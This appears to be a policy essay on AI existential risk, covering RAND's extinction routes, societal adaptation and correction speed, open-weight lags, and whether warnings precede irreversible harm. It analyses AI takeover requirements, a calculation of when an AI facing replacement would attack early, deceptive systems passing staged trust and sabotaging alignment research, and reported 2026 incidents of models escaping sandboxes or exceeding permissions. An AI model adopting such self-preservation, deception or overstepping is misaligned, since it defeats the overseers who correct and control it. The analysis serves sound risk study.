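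The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to combine the tasks into one project. But today's models are considerably better than those of mid-2025, and the trial covered only beginners. An AI system that recruited people would presumably prefer experienced ones, who would already have the manual skills but would also be more likely to notice that a project was dangerous. The trial is decent evidence that a chatbot did not quickly give beginners a virologist's skills in 2025, but weak evidence about what a more capable system could do with trained staff.

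### RAND's three routes to extinction

Even a successful attack with a terrible weapon might leave survivors. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 report from the research organisation RAND, examines this possibility. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then looked for a counterexample in nuclear war, disease and deliberate changes to the climate.

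They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave survivors, because people are so numerous and spread out.

Disease seemed more dangerous. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 3,000 survivors, an attack would have to kill all but about one person in 2.7 million. Isolated communities would be the main obstacle, since they would cut themselves off once they heard about the pandemic. The team couldn't say whether AI was likely to cause extinction this way but didn't rule it out.

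A few hundred million tonnes of certain industrial gases, which trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, could make the whole planet uninhabitable, according to Vermeer. Climate change from carbon dioxide would not be enough. The world makes more plastic than that by weight each year, but it is still an enormous amount of gas to produce in secret. Of the three routes, this one seems to depend most on slow physical construction, and it would give people the most time to notice.

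RAND concluded that an AI system would need four things to cause extinction:

- the objective of causing it
- control of the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it

Without all four, the attempt would fail. RAND accepts that people could stand in for robots at first. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's view that once a pandemic had killed enough people, the infrastructure AI needs "would almost certainly shut down". The AI could not then hunt for survivors, so robots matter much more at the end of an extinction attempt than at the beginning.

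The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, replied that RAND had set too high a threshold. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) argues that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. In May 1940, German bombs killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. By the Observatory's reasoning, an AI system would need only enough force to make people surrender, and it could then do what it wanted, however long that took.

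The Observatory is right that control is easier to achieve than extinction, and a permanent loss of control would also be an existential catastrophe. But Rotterdam is a poor example of conquest without forces on the ground. Germany had already invaded with a large army, which stayed to enforce the surrender. An AI system without robots would need soldiers and police to obey it, or a weapon frightening enough to make people obey without them.

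RAND's conclusion about nuclear war is also less comforting than it seems, because the team considered only human extinction, not a permanent failure to recover. The Sociable quotes RAND's warning that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

### What AI would lose without people

An AI system that destroyed the human economy would soon lose its electricity. Power stations need fuel, operators and repairs, and a data centre's backup generators usually have enough fuel for only a few days. A small data centre with its own solar panels and batteries might last much longer.

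The chips would fail more slowly. During 54 days of training its Llama 3 model in 2024, Meta traced about 220 interruptions to faulty processors or their memory, in a group of 16,384 processors. Even if every fault had been permanent, at that rate about 9% of the processors would have failed in a year, and half would still have worked after seven years. But the system could not easily replace them. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it depends on thousands of suppliers.

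If an AI system's goals required it to keep running for decades, it would have a strong reason not to kill the people who maintained it. It would do better to wait until robots could run power stations, mines and chip factories, so slow robot production would delay the danger from such a system. This protection would weaken as robots became able to do many different jobs. A RAND policy paper warns that advanced AI combined with mobile, dexterous robots could create a "systemic vulnerability", and recommends designing robots for specialised work.

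A system that expected its developer to replace it might not wait, however. Attacking early makes sense for such a system if:

chance of success now > chance of surviving until robots are ready × chance of success then

Suppose an attack by an AI system would have a 5% chance of success today and a 90% chance once there were enough robots. If the system had only a 4% chance of lasting that long without its developer changing or deleting it, waiting would give it a 3.6% chance of success overall, so it would do slightly better to attack now, even though it would probably fail.

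An AI's dependence on people doesn't restrain a malicious human user. Someone who wants to kill as many people as possible may not care whether the AI survives, or even whether they do. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which preached a coming apocalypse, killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. It had also tried to use biological weapons but failed, despite having plenty of money and trained scientists. Technical failures kept the cult from killing more people, and advice from an AI might have helped it avoid some of those failures.

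An AI system could also help start a nuclear war by accident, without any motive. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles that didn't exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. An AI system could give commanders false warnings that were more convincing, and it would need no robots because the missiles already exist. Vermeer says that none of RAND's extinction scenarios could happen by accident, but an accidental nuclear war could still kill billions of people and leave the survivors unable to rebuild.

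An AI system without robots could also rely on people to keep infrastructure running. After the Dutch surrender in 1940, most Dutch officials stayed in their jobs, so Germany did not need to replace them to run the country. An AI system that controlled a government, or could credibly threaten one, might similarly leave engineers in power stations and technicians in chip factories. Many would probably keep working because they needed their wages and their families needed electricity.

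As long as the system depended on those workers, they could shut it down if enough of them stopped work together. But they would have to organise without the system detecting it, and cutting off its electricity might also cut off homes and hospitals. Once robots could do the same work, a strike would no longer shut the system down.

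## How societies correct harm and prepare for new capabilities

While an AI system needs human workers, people have time to act against it, but the time helps only if they use it. Societal adaptation means reducing the expected harm from an AI capability without making the AI less capable or less widely used, for example by changing laws, equipment or habits.

### Avoidance, defence and remedy

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, divide the path from a new AI capability to serious damage into five steps. Developers create the capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and the harm leads to wider damage. Much of AI safety policy acts on the first two steps, for example by training a model to refuse some requests. Adaptation acts on the last three:

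- Avoidance makes the dangerous use less likely.
- Defence makes it less likely that the use causes the initial harm.
- Remedy limits the damage that follows.

Bernardi and colleagues think adaptation will become more important because, as a capability gets cheaper, it becomes harder to control who has it. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later a company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models, each using more computing power than GPT-3's training did.

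One example is a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers. Companies, governments and armies might hand over more and more decisions to AI because it seems cheaper or better, without anyone intending harm. The initial harm occurs when AI makes high-stakes decisions on a large scale and no person can effectively check them. The wider damage could range from a few terrible decisions to an existential catastrophe, if the systems' goals conflict with human ones.

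For avoidance, a government could forbid automated decisions in certain jobs until the systems had proved trustworthy, much as drug regulators require trials before a medicine goes on sale. For defence, it could require a person to approve the most serious decisions, as a US Senate bill proposed in 2023 for nuclear launches. Auditors could check an AI system's decisions before they took effect, and other experts could test the auditors by trying to fool them. For remedy, a public agency could remove a harmful AI system from its role, a power that Bernardi and colleagues compare to antitrust enforcement. Institutions could also share reports of failures, which might reveal patterns that no single institution could see.

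These measures could easily fail together. Bernardi and colleagues point out that AI's work may become too complicated for people to supervise alone, so they would rely on AI auditors. An official who has to approve 500 decisions a day provides little defence, and an agency can't remove an AI system it depends on. Avoidance seems the most important of the three for this risk, because the other two require the control that people are losing.

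Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which people identify and assess a risk, choose a response, carry it out, measure whether it worked, and start again. They define resilience as a society's capacity to keep doing this. The cycle has much the same parts as correction time, but it can begin with a forecast, before anyone gets hurt. They warn that it may still be too slow if a problem can cause permanent damage after going unchecked for only a short time.

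### How long three corrections took

Past cases suggest roughly how long the cycle takes, although the dates depend partly on what counts as evidence and as an effective remedy.

| | First evidence | Main decision | Effective remedy | Evidence to remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US car safety | 1942: study of how people survive impacts | 1966: federal safety law | About 1990: half of people in cars wear seat belts | 48 years |
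| Flash Crash | 6 May 2010: share prices collapse | 10 June 2010: regulator approves trading pauses for single shares | April 2013: price limits begin | 3 years |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | 1974: paper predicts damage | 1987: Montreal Protocol | 1996: rich countries end most production | 22 years |

By 1930, when more than 30,000 people died on US roads, Americans knew that cars were dangerous, but most safety campaigns blamed drivers. In 1942 the researcher Hugh DeHaven published a study of people who had survived long falls. It showed that the body can withstand enormous forces if something spreads them out, which suggested that better-designed cars could save people in crashes.

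Congress passed a national car safety law 24 years later, after Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* had caused a public outcry. New cars had to have seat belts from 1968, but in the early 1980s only about one person in seven wore one. In 1984, New York became the first state to require people to wear them. Roughly two million Americans died on the roads between DeHaven's study and 1990. Deaths began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a newsletter post on the same framework, rightly treats this as a success, but it was a very slow one.

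The Flash Crash was much faster. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, automated trading helped push US share prices down several per cent within minutes, and most recovered within about half an hour. A safeguard on the Chicago futures exchange stopped the fall by pausing trading for five seconds. It could act that quickly because the exchange had installed it beforehand.

Five weeks after the crash, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved circuit breakers, which pause trading in a share after a sudden price move. It didn't publish its explanation of the crash until the end of September. Regulators can therefore sometimes save time by acting before they fully understand the cause, at least when the remedy disrupts trading as little as a five-minute pause does. A better system, which blocks trades outside a price band, began in April 2013. In August 2015 it caused almost 1,300 pauses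 in one day and added to the confusion, so regulators had to adjust it. Waymo's first fixes for its driverless cars also needed further work.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in many spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, before anyone had observed much damage. But countries agreed to a treaty limiting CFCs only after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low ozone levels, but its data-processing software had flagged them as possible errors.

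CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, so the harm continued after production ended. The World Meteorological Organization expects the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica, 92 years after the first warning. In a simulation by Newman and colleagues (2009) of a world without the treaty, about two thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065.

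The speed of correction seems to have depended largely on how many people had to change what they did. The SEC dealt with a small number of exchanges that could update their software, while car safety required most of the population to adopt new vehicles and new habits. This is mildly encouraging for AI, because only a few laboratories build the most capable systems. A government could probably change how those laboratories test their models faster than it could change how millions of companies use them.

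All three cases are successes, so they don't show how often societies fail to correct a harm. The harms also left plenty of time for correction. Two million road deaths over half a century didn't threaten the country's survival, and the ozone layer could recover. A correction that took 22 years would come too late for a harm that became irreversible in five.

### The European Union's timetable

AI can change greatly while a government is still putting a decision about it into effect, a difficulty that these cases mostly lacked. The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024, more than three years after the European Commission proposed it. It classes uses such as hiring, credit scoring and some police work as high-risk, and requires companies that supply AI for these uses to manage its risks, keep records and make human oversight possible.

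These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days before then, an amending law took effect that postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI built into products such as medical devices, the new date is August 2028. The Commission had proposed a delay largely because the technical standards that companies would use to comply weren't ready.

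The main delay is 16 months. The number of capability doublings that fit into it is:

doublings = length of delay / doubling time

| Doubling time | Doublings in 16 months | Growth | A 12-hour time horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 | 16-fold | about 190 hours |
| 7 months | 2.3 | about 5-fold | about 60 hours |

If METR's trend continues at either rate, the best models will be able to complete software tasks 5 to 16 times as long by the time the duties start. The Act also mostly exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers change the design significantly. So the delay gives companies more time to put such systems on sale first.

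The calculation overstates how much the delay matters for existential risk. Time horizons measure software work, and a hiring tool doesn't become 16 times as dangerous because a model can write longer programs. Rules about records and human oversight may also stay useful as models improve. The Act has separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025 and were not delayed. For the most capable models, these include assessing severe risks and reporting serious incidents. The postponed duties matter more for the risk of gradually handing decisions to AI than for the risk of a dangerous model suddenly appearing.

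### Toner's adaptation buffer

A government that can't act quickly enough after a new danger appears can try to prepare beforehand. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time available for this an adaptation buffer. When a capability first appears, usually only a few companies have it, but others learn to reproduce it more cheaply, and eventually almost anyone can get it. The buffer is the time in between, when people already know what malicious users will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

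The argument depends on the difference between the best model at any moment and a fixed level of capability. The best model gets more expensive to build every year, so only a few companies can build it and a government can keep track of them. But the cost of reproducing a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, falls quickly. Toner writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming chip a couple of years later. A permanent ban on such a capability would have to cover more people every year, and would become more invasive and less effective.

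She sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the wide release of a dangerous capability, or researchers can forecast it earlier. Preparation then succeeds if:

time to prepare < warning before the capability appears + time until it is widely available

Suppose hospitals need ten months to prepare for a new kind of attack, and openly available models match the best private ones after four months. The hospitals then need a credible warning at least six months before the first private model has the capability. Good forecasts can therefore help more than a short delay in release, but only if people act on them. Politicians may not spend much money on a danger that no model yet poses.

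Toner thought one such buffer had already begun in early 2025, when OpenAI reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. The laboratory trial with beginners later found no clear benefit from AI, so the warning probably came early, which gives society more time to prepare.

She doesn't claim that buffers will be long enough. She doesn't "particularly like our chances" if AI advances so fast that several new dangers arrive within a few years. A buffer can also disappear suddenly if someone finds a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Her argument covers misuse by people and leaves out AI takeover.

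### How much time the open-weight lag gives

The best evidence on the length of the buffer comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. The developer of a closed model can block a user or withdraw the model, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it. Users can also remove its safeguards.

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index since January 2026, compared with three months in its estimate from an earlier period. In cybersecurity, AISI reported a lag of four to seven months in 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at six to seven months in October 2026, so it isn't clear that the gap is still shrinking.

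The real gap may be longer than these tests suggest. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post, compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't train for, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If so, the gap might be closer to eight months than to Epoch AI's four. AISI and its US counterpart also found, in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), that the model, which Moonshot AI planned to release openly, performed "significantly below" the newest closed models.

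The buffer could also be shorter than the gap between closed and open models, because a criminal who steals a closed model's weights doesn't have to wait for an open one. The stolen copy would also lack the developer's monitoring. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of such a theft up to December 2025, but it concluded that AI data centres might not withstand the best-equipped attackers.

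Four to eight months is enough for some preparation, such as installing a typical software patch or approving the SEC's first circuit breakers. It is too short for the SEC's improved system, which took three years, or for the European Union's extra 16 months. A water company that replaces a twentieth of its old controllers each year would replace only about 3% of them in eight months.

### Repairing DNA screening before an attack

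A repair to DNA screening is one example of successful preparation. Companies that make DNA to order check customers' requests for dangerous sequences. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether the companies' screening software would recognise dangerous proteins that AI had redesigned.

Wittmann and colleagues used freely available AI tools to design more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern, and ran them through four screening programs. They worked entirely on computers and made none of the proteins. The weakest program flagged fewer than a quarter of the variants. The researchers shared the results confidentially with the programs' developers and worked with them on a fix, which took about ten months. Afterwards, the programs flagged 72% of the variants on average, and 97% of those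 most likely to work like the original proteins.

The figures before and after the repair aren't quite comparable, because one is for the weakest program and the others are averages. The tests also can't show how many of the variants would have been dangerous. Still, the repair was clearly a large improvement, and people made it before any known attack.

The repair was quick because few people had to agree and they could fix the problem with software. Even so, ten months is longer than most estimates of the open-weight lag. Anyone could already download the protein design tools when the project began, so by Toner's definition there was no buffer left. The repair came in time because nobody had exploited the weakness, which may have been partly luck. The repair protects people only if companies use the improved software, and many countries don't require them to screen orders.

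### Resilience or nonproliferation

If preparation takes longer than the buffer, governments could try to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading by limiting the number of people who can obtain powerful AI. This approach, called nonproliferation, could include export controls on chips, licences for developers or a ban on open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly oppose it and want governments to invest in resilience instead.

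"AI as Normal Technology", a Knight First Amendment Institute essay, argues that nonproliferation, or limiting who can build and obtain powerful models, can't work for long because the knowledge needed to build them is already widespread and the cost keeps falling. It would also make society depend on a single barrier, leaving few other defences if someone leaked a model's weights. And if most software relied on the same few models, one flaw could expose all of it, as happened when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

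Kapoor and Narayanan cite two historical precedents in the Knight First Amendment Institute's 2026 essay on government intervention. For years, automated tools have found software flaws at a scale no person could match. Although anyone could download these tools, they came to be used mainly for defense. In the 1990s, the US government tried to restrict encryption software because criminals might use it. The restrictions eventually ended, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

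They would give defenders wide access to AI and help schools, hospitals and power companies test their own systems. They would also extend bug bounties, which are payments for reporting flaws, beyond technology companies. Against biological attacks, they favour better screening of DNA orders and tighter tracking of dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the attacker had used AI.

Critics answer that wide access leaves society less time to adapt. If a developer releases a model openly as soon as it is ready, defenders get no head start in preparing for what it can do. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that the narrowing gap between open-weight and frontier models gives defenders less time to prepare. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) takes a middle position on open-weight AI, arguing that preparation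 for misuse should reinforce controls on the most dangerous models but not replace them.

Kapoor and Narayanan reply that restrictions would add a few months at most. But if the buffer is only four months, another three would almost double it. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that limiting access might help in the short run, and Toner, who opposes permanent nonproliferation, supports temporary delays. The practical disagreement about misuse is therefore smaller than it first appears, and is mostly about how long to delay a release and whether defenders would use the extra time. The slow patching of open-source software during Anthropic's Project Glasswing suggests extra time alone isn't enough.

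The disagreement is deeper over systems more capable than the people defending against them. Toner is much less hopeful that societies could adapt to such systems, because people have long experience with criminals who have better tools but none with machines smarter than themselves. Defensive AI may not help much either, because if the most capable system in existence is the one out of control, defenders have to rely on something weaker or on copies of a system they can't trust.

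Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that open releases and wide access to defensive AI, which help if AI is a normal technology, might make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing these policies cautiously and being ready to change course. I think this recommendation is the weakest part of their position, because a government that changes course can forbid further open releases but can't undo earlier ones.

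They argue more convincingly that some safety measures that centralise control could strengthen the system people fear. These measures also give AI systems more autonomy or more access to private data, for example so that a chatbot can judge whether a request is malicious. Some restrictions, such as chip export controls, avoid this problem. Toner thinks these controls could limit who builds the largest computing clusters, though they could never stop someone from running a small model in a basement. That makes them more useful against loss of control of the most advanced AI systems than against terrorism.

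### How prepared countries are

Advocates of resilience don't claim that societies have achieved it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current efforts as "uneven and largely untested". Some measures, such as plans for responding to cyberattacks, are fairly mature, while others, such as software that detects AI-generated content, are at an early stage. There is little evidence of how well most of them would work against AI.

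The report sorts measures by whether they help a society resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it or adapt afterwards. For a biological attack, DNA screening helps a society resist, quarantine helps it absorb the shock, vaccine stockpiles help it recover, and stronger international rules would help it adapt. A weakness in one place can undo good preparation in another. After Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights remained delayed because damaged roads and railways kept staff from getting to work.

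Lack of funding is a large part of the problem. The benefits of resilience are spread across society, so no single company has much reason to pay for it. AISI offered grants worth up to £4 million in total for projects to protect societal systems, and Microsoft and OpenAI set up a $2 million fund. Private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024, several thousand times as much as the two combined. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to causes that include AI resilience, which would narrow the gap if much of it went to resilience. Bernardi and colleagues cite figures showing that adaptation receives about 27% of the money in climate policy, where the distinction between prevention and adaptation is older.

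In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025), Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues tried to measure how well prepared a particular country is. Their framework has separate indicators for vulnerability (the conditions that expose a society to harm), coping capacity (its ability to respond straight after a shock) and adaptive capacity (longer-term measures that reduce the risk). They tested it on Australia, using public data on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological attacks.

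The results depended heavily on the indicator. The International Telecommunication Union ranks Australia in its top group for cybersecurity, yet only 15% of Australian government bodies met the required cybersecurity practices in 2024. The country scored 100% for real-time disease surveillance but had no rule requiring companies to screen synthetic DNA before selling it. It had 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 4.6 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The evidence is also thin, and one entry in the table is a B-minus that the AI model Claude gave Australia's emergency health plan.

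Gandhi and colleagues could suggest improvements, such as larger medical stockpiles, but they couldn't say whether Australia was adequately prepared because they had no standard for adequacy and no comparable assessments of other countries. They also considered including loss of control over AI but left it out because nobody has defined it well enough to measure a society's preparation for it.

Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, adapted the framework to companies that deploy AI agents and tested it on Microsoft's public documents. They warn that "resilience" could become a buzzword that shifts responsibility from the companies that create a risk to the people exposed to it. For example, a hospital can install better backups, but it has no influence over when AI companies release new models.

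Researchers are at least paying more attention to societal resilience. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds it to the previous edition's three main areas of research: assessing risks, developing safer systems and controlling them after deployment.

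## Whether warnings come before harm is irreversible

Societies can prepare for a forecast danger, but they usually spend heavily and pass laws only after something has gone wrong. People can learn from an AI failure only if it happens early enough for them to act and they notice it, work out its cause and survive it. For example, a chatbot that gave slightly harmful medical advice might fail early and kill few people without anyone noticing, while an engineered pandemic would be obvious, but probably too late for people to act.

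### Trust earned in small tasks

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to discover bad behaviour early because organisations test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with more important ones. Their example is a robot sent to fetch paperclips.

The argument doesn't require developers to test their systems well. Narayanan and Kapoor mention Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, "Sydney", which behaved wildly in long conversations, evidently because its developers hadn't expected anyone to exchange more than a few messages with it. Users soon found the fault, and the chatbot didn't control anything important.

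OpenAI returned a model to limited internal use under new controls, according to IT Brief New Zealand. In one incident, the model found many stuck programs and issued a command that would have stopped every program it had permission to stop, but the command timed out before it ran. OpenAI said that deploying the model in stages let it close gaps before more employees got access, and that deployment reveals behaviour that earlier tests miss.

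How much a good record should reassure us depends on how likely a dangerous system is to give itself away. Suppose we start with a probability p that a system is dangerous, and each stage of deployment has a probability d of exposing a dangerous system. If safe systems always pass and the stages are independent, then after n clean stages:

chance the system is dangerous = p(1 - d)^n / (p(1 - d)^n + 1 - p)

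Suppose a system initially has a 10% chance of being dangerous and passes ten stages. If each stage had a 50% chance of exposing a dangerous system, the chance that this one is dangerous falls to about 0.01%. If each stage had only a 1% chance, it falls only to about 9%, so the clean record is almost no evidence that the system is safe.

A clumsy system is like the first case, and a deceptive one may be like the second. The stages may not be independent either. A system that behaves well because it can tell it doesn't have enough power yet will pass the tenth stage for the same reason it passed the first.

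### The argument that there is only one attempt

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that graded trust fails when it matters most, because engineers can practise only on systems too weak to take over. They expect that somebody will eventually build a system that could take over, and the safety methods will have to work on it the first time, because nobody would be left to correct a mistake. They compare this to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't retrieve after launch.

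NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one piece of software used American units where another expected metric ones. Navigators noticed during the flight that something was slightly off but didn't find the cause in time. NASA could learn from the loss and build other probes, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humanity couldn't recover from a similar failure with advanced AI.

The argument assumes that a failure by a sufficiently capable system would be final, and that experience with weaker systems is a poor guide to how that system will behave. The first assumption is true more or less by definition, but the second is much more debatable. If the weaker systems are only slightly weaker and were trained in much the same way, practice on them should help, even if it can't prove that the next system is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor expect progress to be gradual enough for this kind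 of learning. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that the weaker systems never had a real opportunity to take over, so their good behaviour doesn't show what a system would do if it had one.

The phrase "one attempt" is slightly misleading, because later systems could still fail catastrophically even if the first such system succeeded. If each of 20 successive systems had a 2% chance of failing catastrophically, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 33%.

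### Can AI catch deceptive AI?

Narayanan and Kapoor's main reply to the problem of deception is that AI also helps developers detect it. If detection fails, a deceptive system still has to get past the defences that protect banks, power stations and other targets from ordinary attackers.

It is reasonable to hope that warnings will come before harm is irreversible, but detection is hard to check. Researchers can measure how often a detector catches systems they already know to be deceptive, but they can't count the unknown ones it misses. It may also become harder to follow what models are doing. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) quotes Nat Purser, who works on policy at an institute that favours mandatory audits, as saying that more powerful models are harder to oversee.

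In his Astral Codex Ten post on AI, Scott Alexander expects an arms race in which researchers develop good tools for detecting when an AI is deceiving them, and companies then train AI systems to pass those tests. The training sometimes removes the deception and sometimes teaches the systems to hide it better. In the scenario he considers most likely, the detection tools win. But he thinks the opposite could easily happen, and says many of the best-informed alignment researchers are more pessimistic than he is.

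Alexander also considers AI systems that might sabotage the alignment research they do. To align its successor to its own goals, such a system would have to do good research in secret while showing people convincing fakes, because bad work alone wouldn't be enough. He thinks people could plausibly catch it.

### Waiting for better evidence

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and further observation could settle whether it is. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and more measurements then resolved the question. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to prioritize reducing this kind of uncertainty.

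The AI Futures Project replies that people who wait for better evidence can run out of time. It cites a 3 March 2020 article in which the economist Tyler Cowen described two views of the new coronavirus. "Growthers" extrapolated from its rapid spread in Wuhan. "Base-raters" thought very bad outcomes were unlikely because the world doesn't usually change that fast. Both groups had the same data, and by the time it was clear which group was right, the virus had spread around the world. The AI Futures Project concedes that other scares came to nothing, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910.

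The asteroid comparison seems to overstate the case for waiting. Astronomers can measure an asteroid's path without letting it hit anything. Some AI research, including work on models' internals, can similarly study dangers before they cause harm, and it deserves a lot of funding. But if a system behaves well until it has enough power, the clearest evidence of the danger might be the catastrophe itself.

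### The point of no return and the warning shot

Alexander defines the point of no return as the point after which people would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity. The AI might be able to eliminate humanity immediately, or it might control so much of the government and economy that people could no longer coordinate to change course. Under this definition, the point could pass without anyone noticing at the time.

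He gives a 25% chance that the point of no return comes within 3 years of the arrival of AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, a 50% chance that it comes within 10 years and a 75% chance that it comes within 50. He calls these numbers "hand-wavey". He thinks reaching the point of no return probably requires superhuman AI that has spread widely, or even more capable AI that has spread less. The point could come sooner if AI became persuasive enough to talk people out of stopping it.

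Alexander defines a warning shot as a specific AI disaster or near-disaster that scares people about AI as much as the September 11 attacks scared them about terrorism or COVID scared them in March 2020. He estimates a 50% chance that one will happen before the point of no return.

Part of his case for expecting a warning shot is that AI systems are becoming useful faster than they are ceasing to make stupid mistakes. At some point a system may be clever enough to run something important and deliberately do damage with it, but not patient enough to wait until nobody could stop it. Even a patient system might act early if it expected its developer to replace it.

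The case against expecting such warnings is that slow deployment could itself prevent them. People will probably give AI control of dangerous systems only gradually, after they have fixed the errors in less important uses. This prevents accidents, including the medium-sized disasters that would frighten people. Meanwhile, an AI in a laboratory could become superintelligent, and Alexander expects such a system to be smart enough to lie in wait. The public would have seen only small failures, such as a driverless car crash, which companies and journalists can dismiss as ordinary bugs.

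Suppose a laboratory produces a new generation of AI every six months, and power companies test each one for four years before they let it control anything important. By the time the first generation is running in a power station and fails, the laboratory already has the ninth. The failure is a warning about a system eight generations out of date. If the power companies had tested it for only one year, they would have had more accidents, but the evidence would have been more relevant to the laboratory's newest system.

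Slow deployment therefore has to come with some other way of learning about the newest systems, such as outside inspection of laboratories. Reckless deployment wouldn't necessarily be safer, since the accidents could be terrible and might teach people nothing about deception.

Alexander also estimates a 20% chance that, with companies' present safety efforts, the first AI systems to pass the point of no return will want to eliminate humanity. If their hostility were independent of whether a warning shot came first, the chance of a hostile system passing that point with no warning would be 10%. The two probably aren't independent, because a warning is more likely if hostile systems are erratic and less likely if they are patient. He thinks the chance of hostility would be 50% if companies did only as much safety work as ordinary commercial incentives encourage. So by his estimates, a warning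 that made companies try harder could greatly reduce that chance.

### What companies did after the warnings of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 tested whether companies respond to warnings. OpenAI says that immediately afterwards it stopped running its frontier models in research clusters for work that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported in late August that the largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted it on 28 August.

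Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the company added that the attack had shown how urgent they were. OpenAI expected the safeguards to increase the computing needed for some parts of training by an average of 20%. It also began to rewrite the Preparedness Framework, its main safety policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

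On 20 September, about three weeks after its large training run restarted, OpenAI found that a research model had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training for a second time that same day, whereas it had taken nine days to trace the July attack to its own agents. Training resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

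OpenAI also now has its most advanced models practise on stored copies of web pages during training, rather than on the live internet, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*. This change could last, but only as long as OpenAI wants it to. Outsiders can't yet say how well the repairs worked. The safety groups METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

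In late September Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in internal tests the model didn't reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. This is roughly how Narayanan and Kapoor describe graded trust working. But the company didn't stop developing such models, and by December AISI was reporting results for GPT-6.2 Astra.

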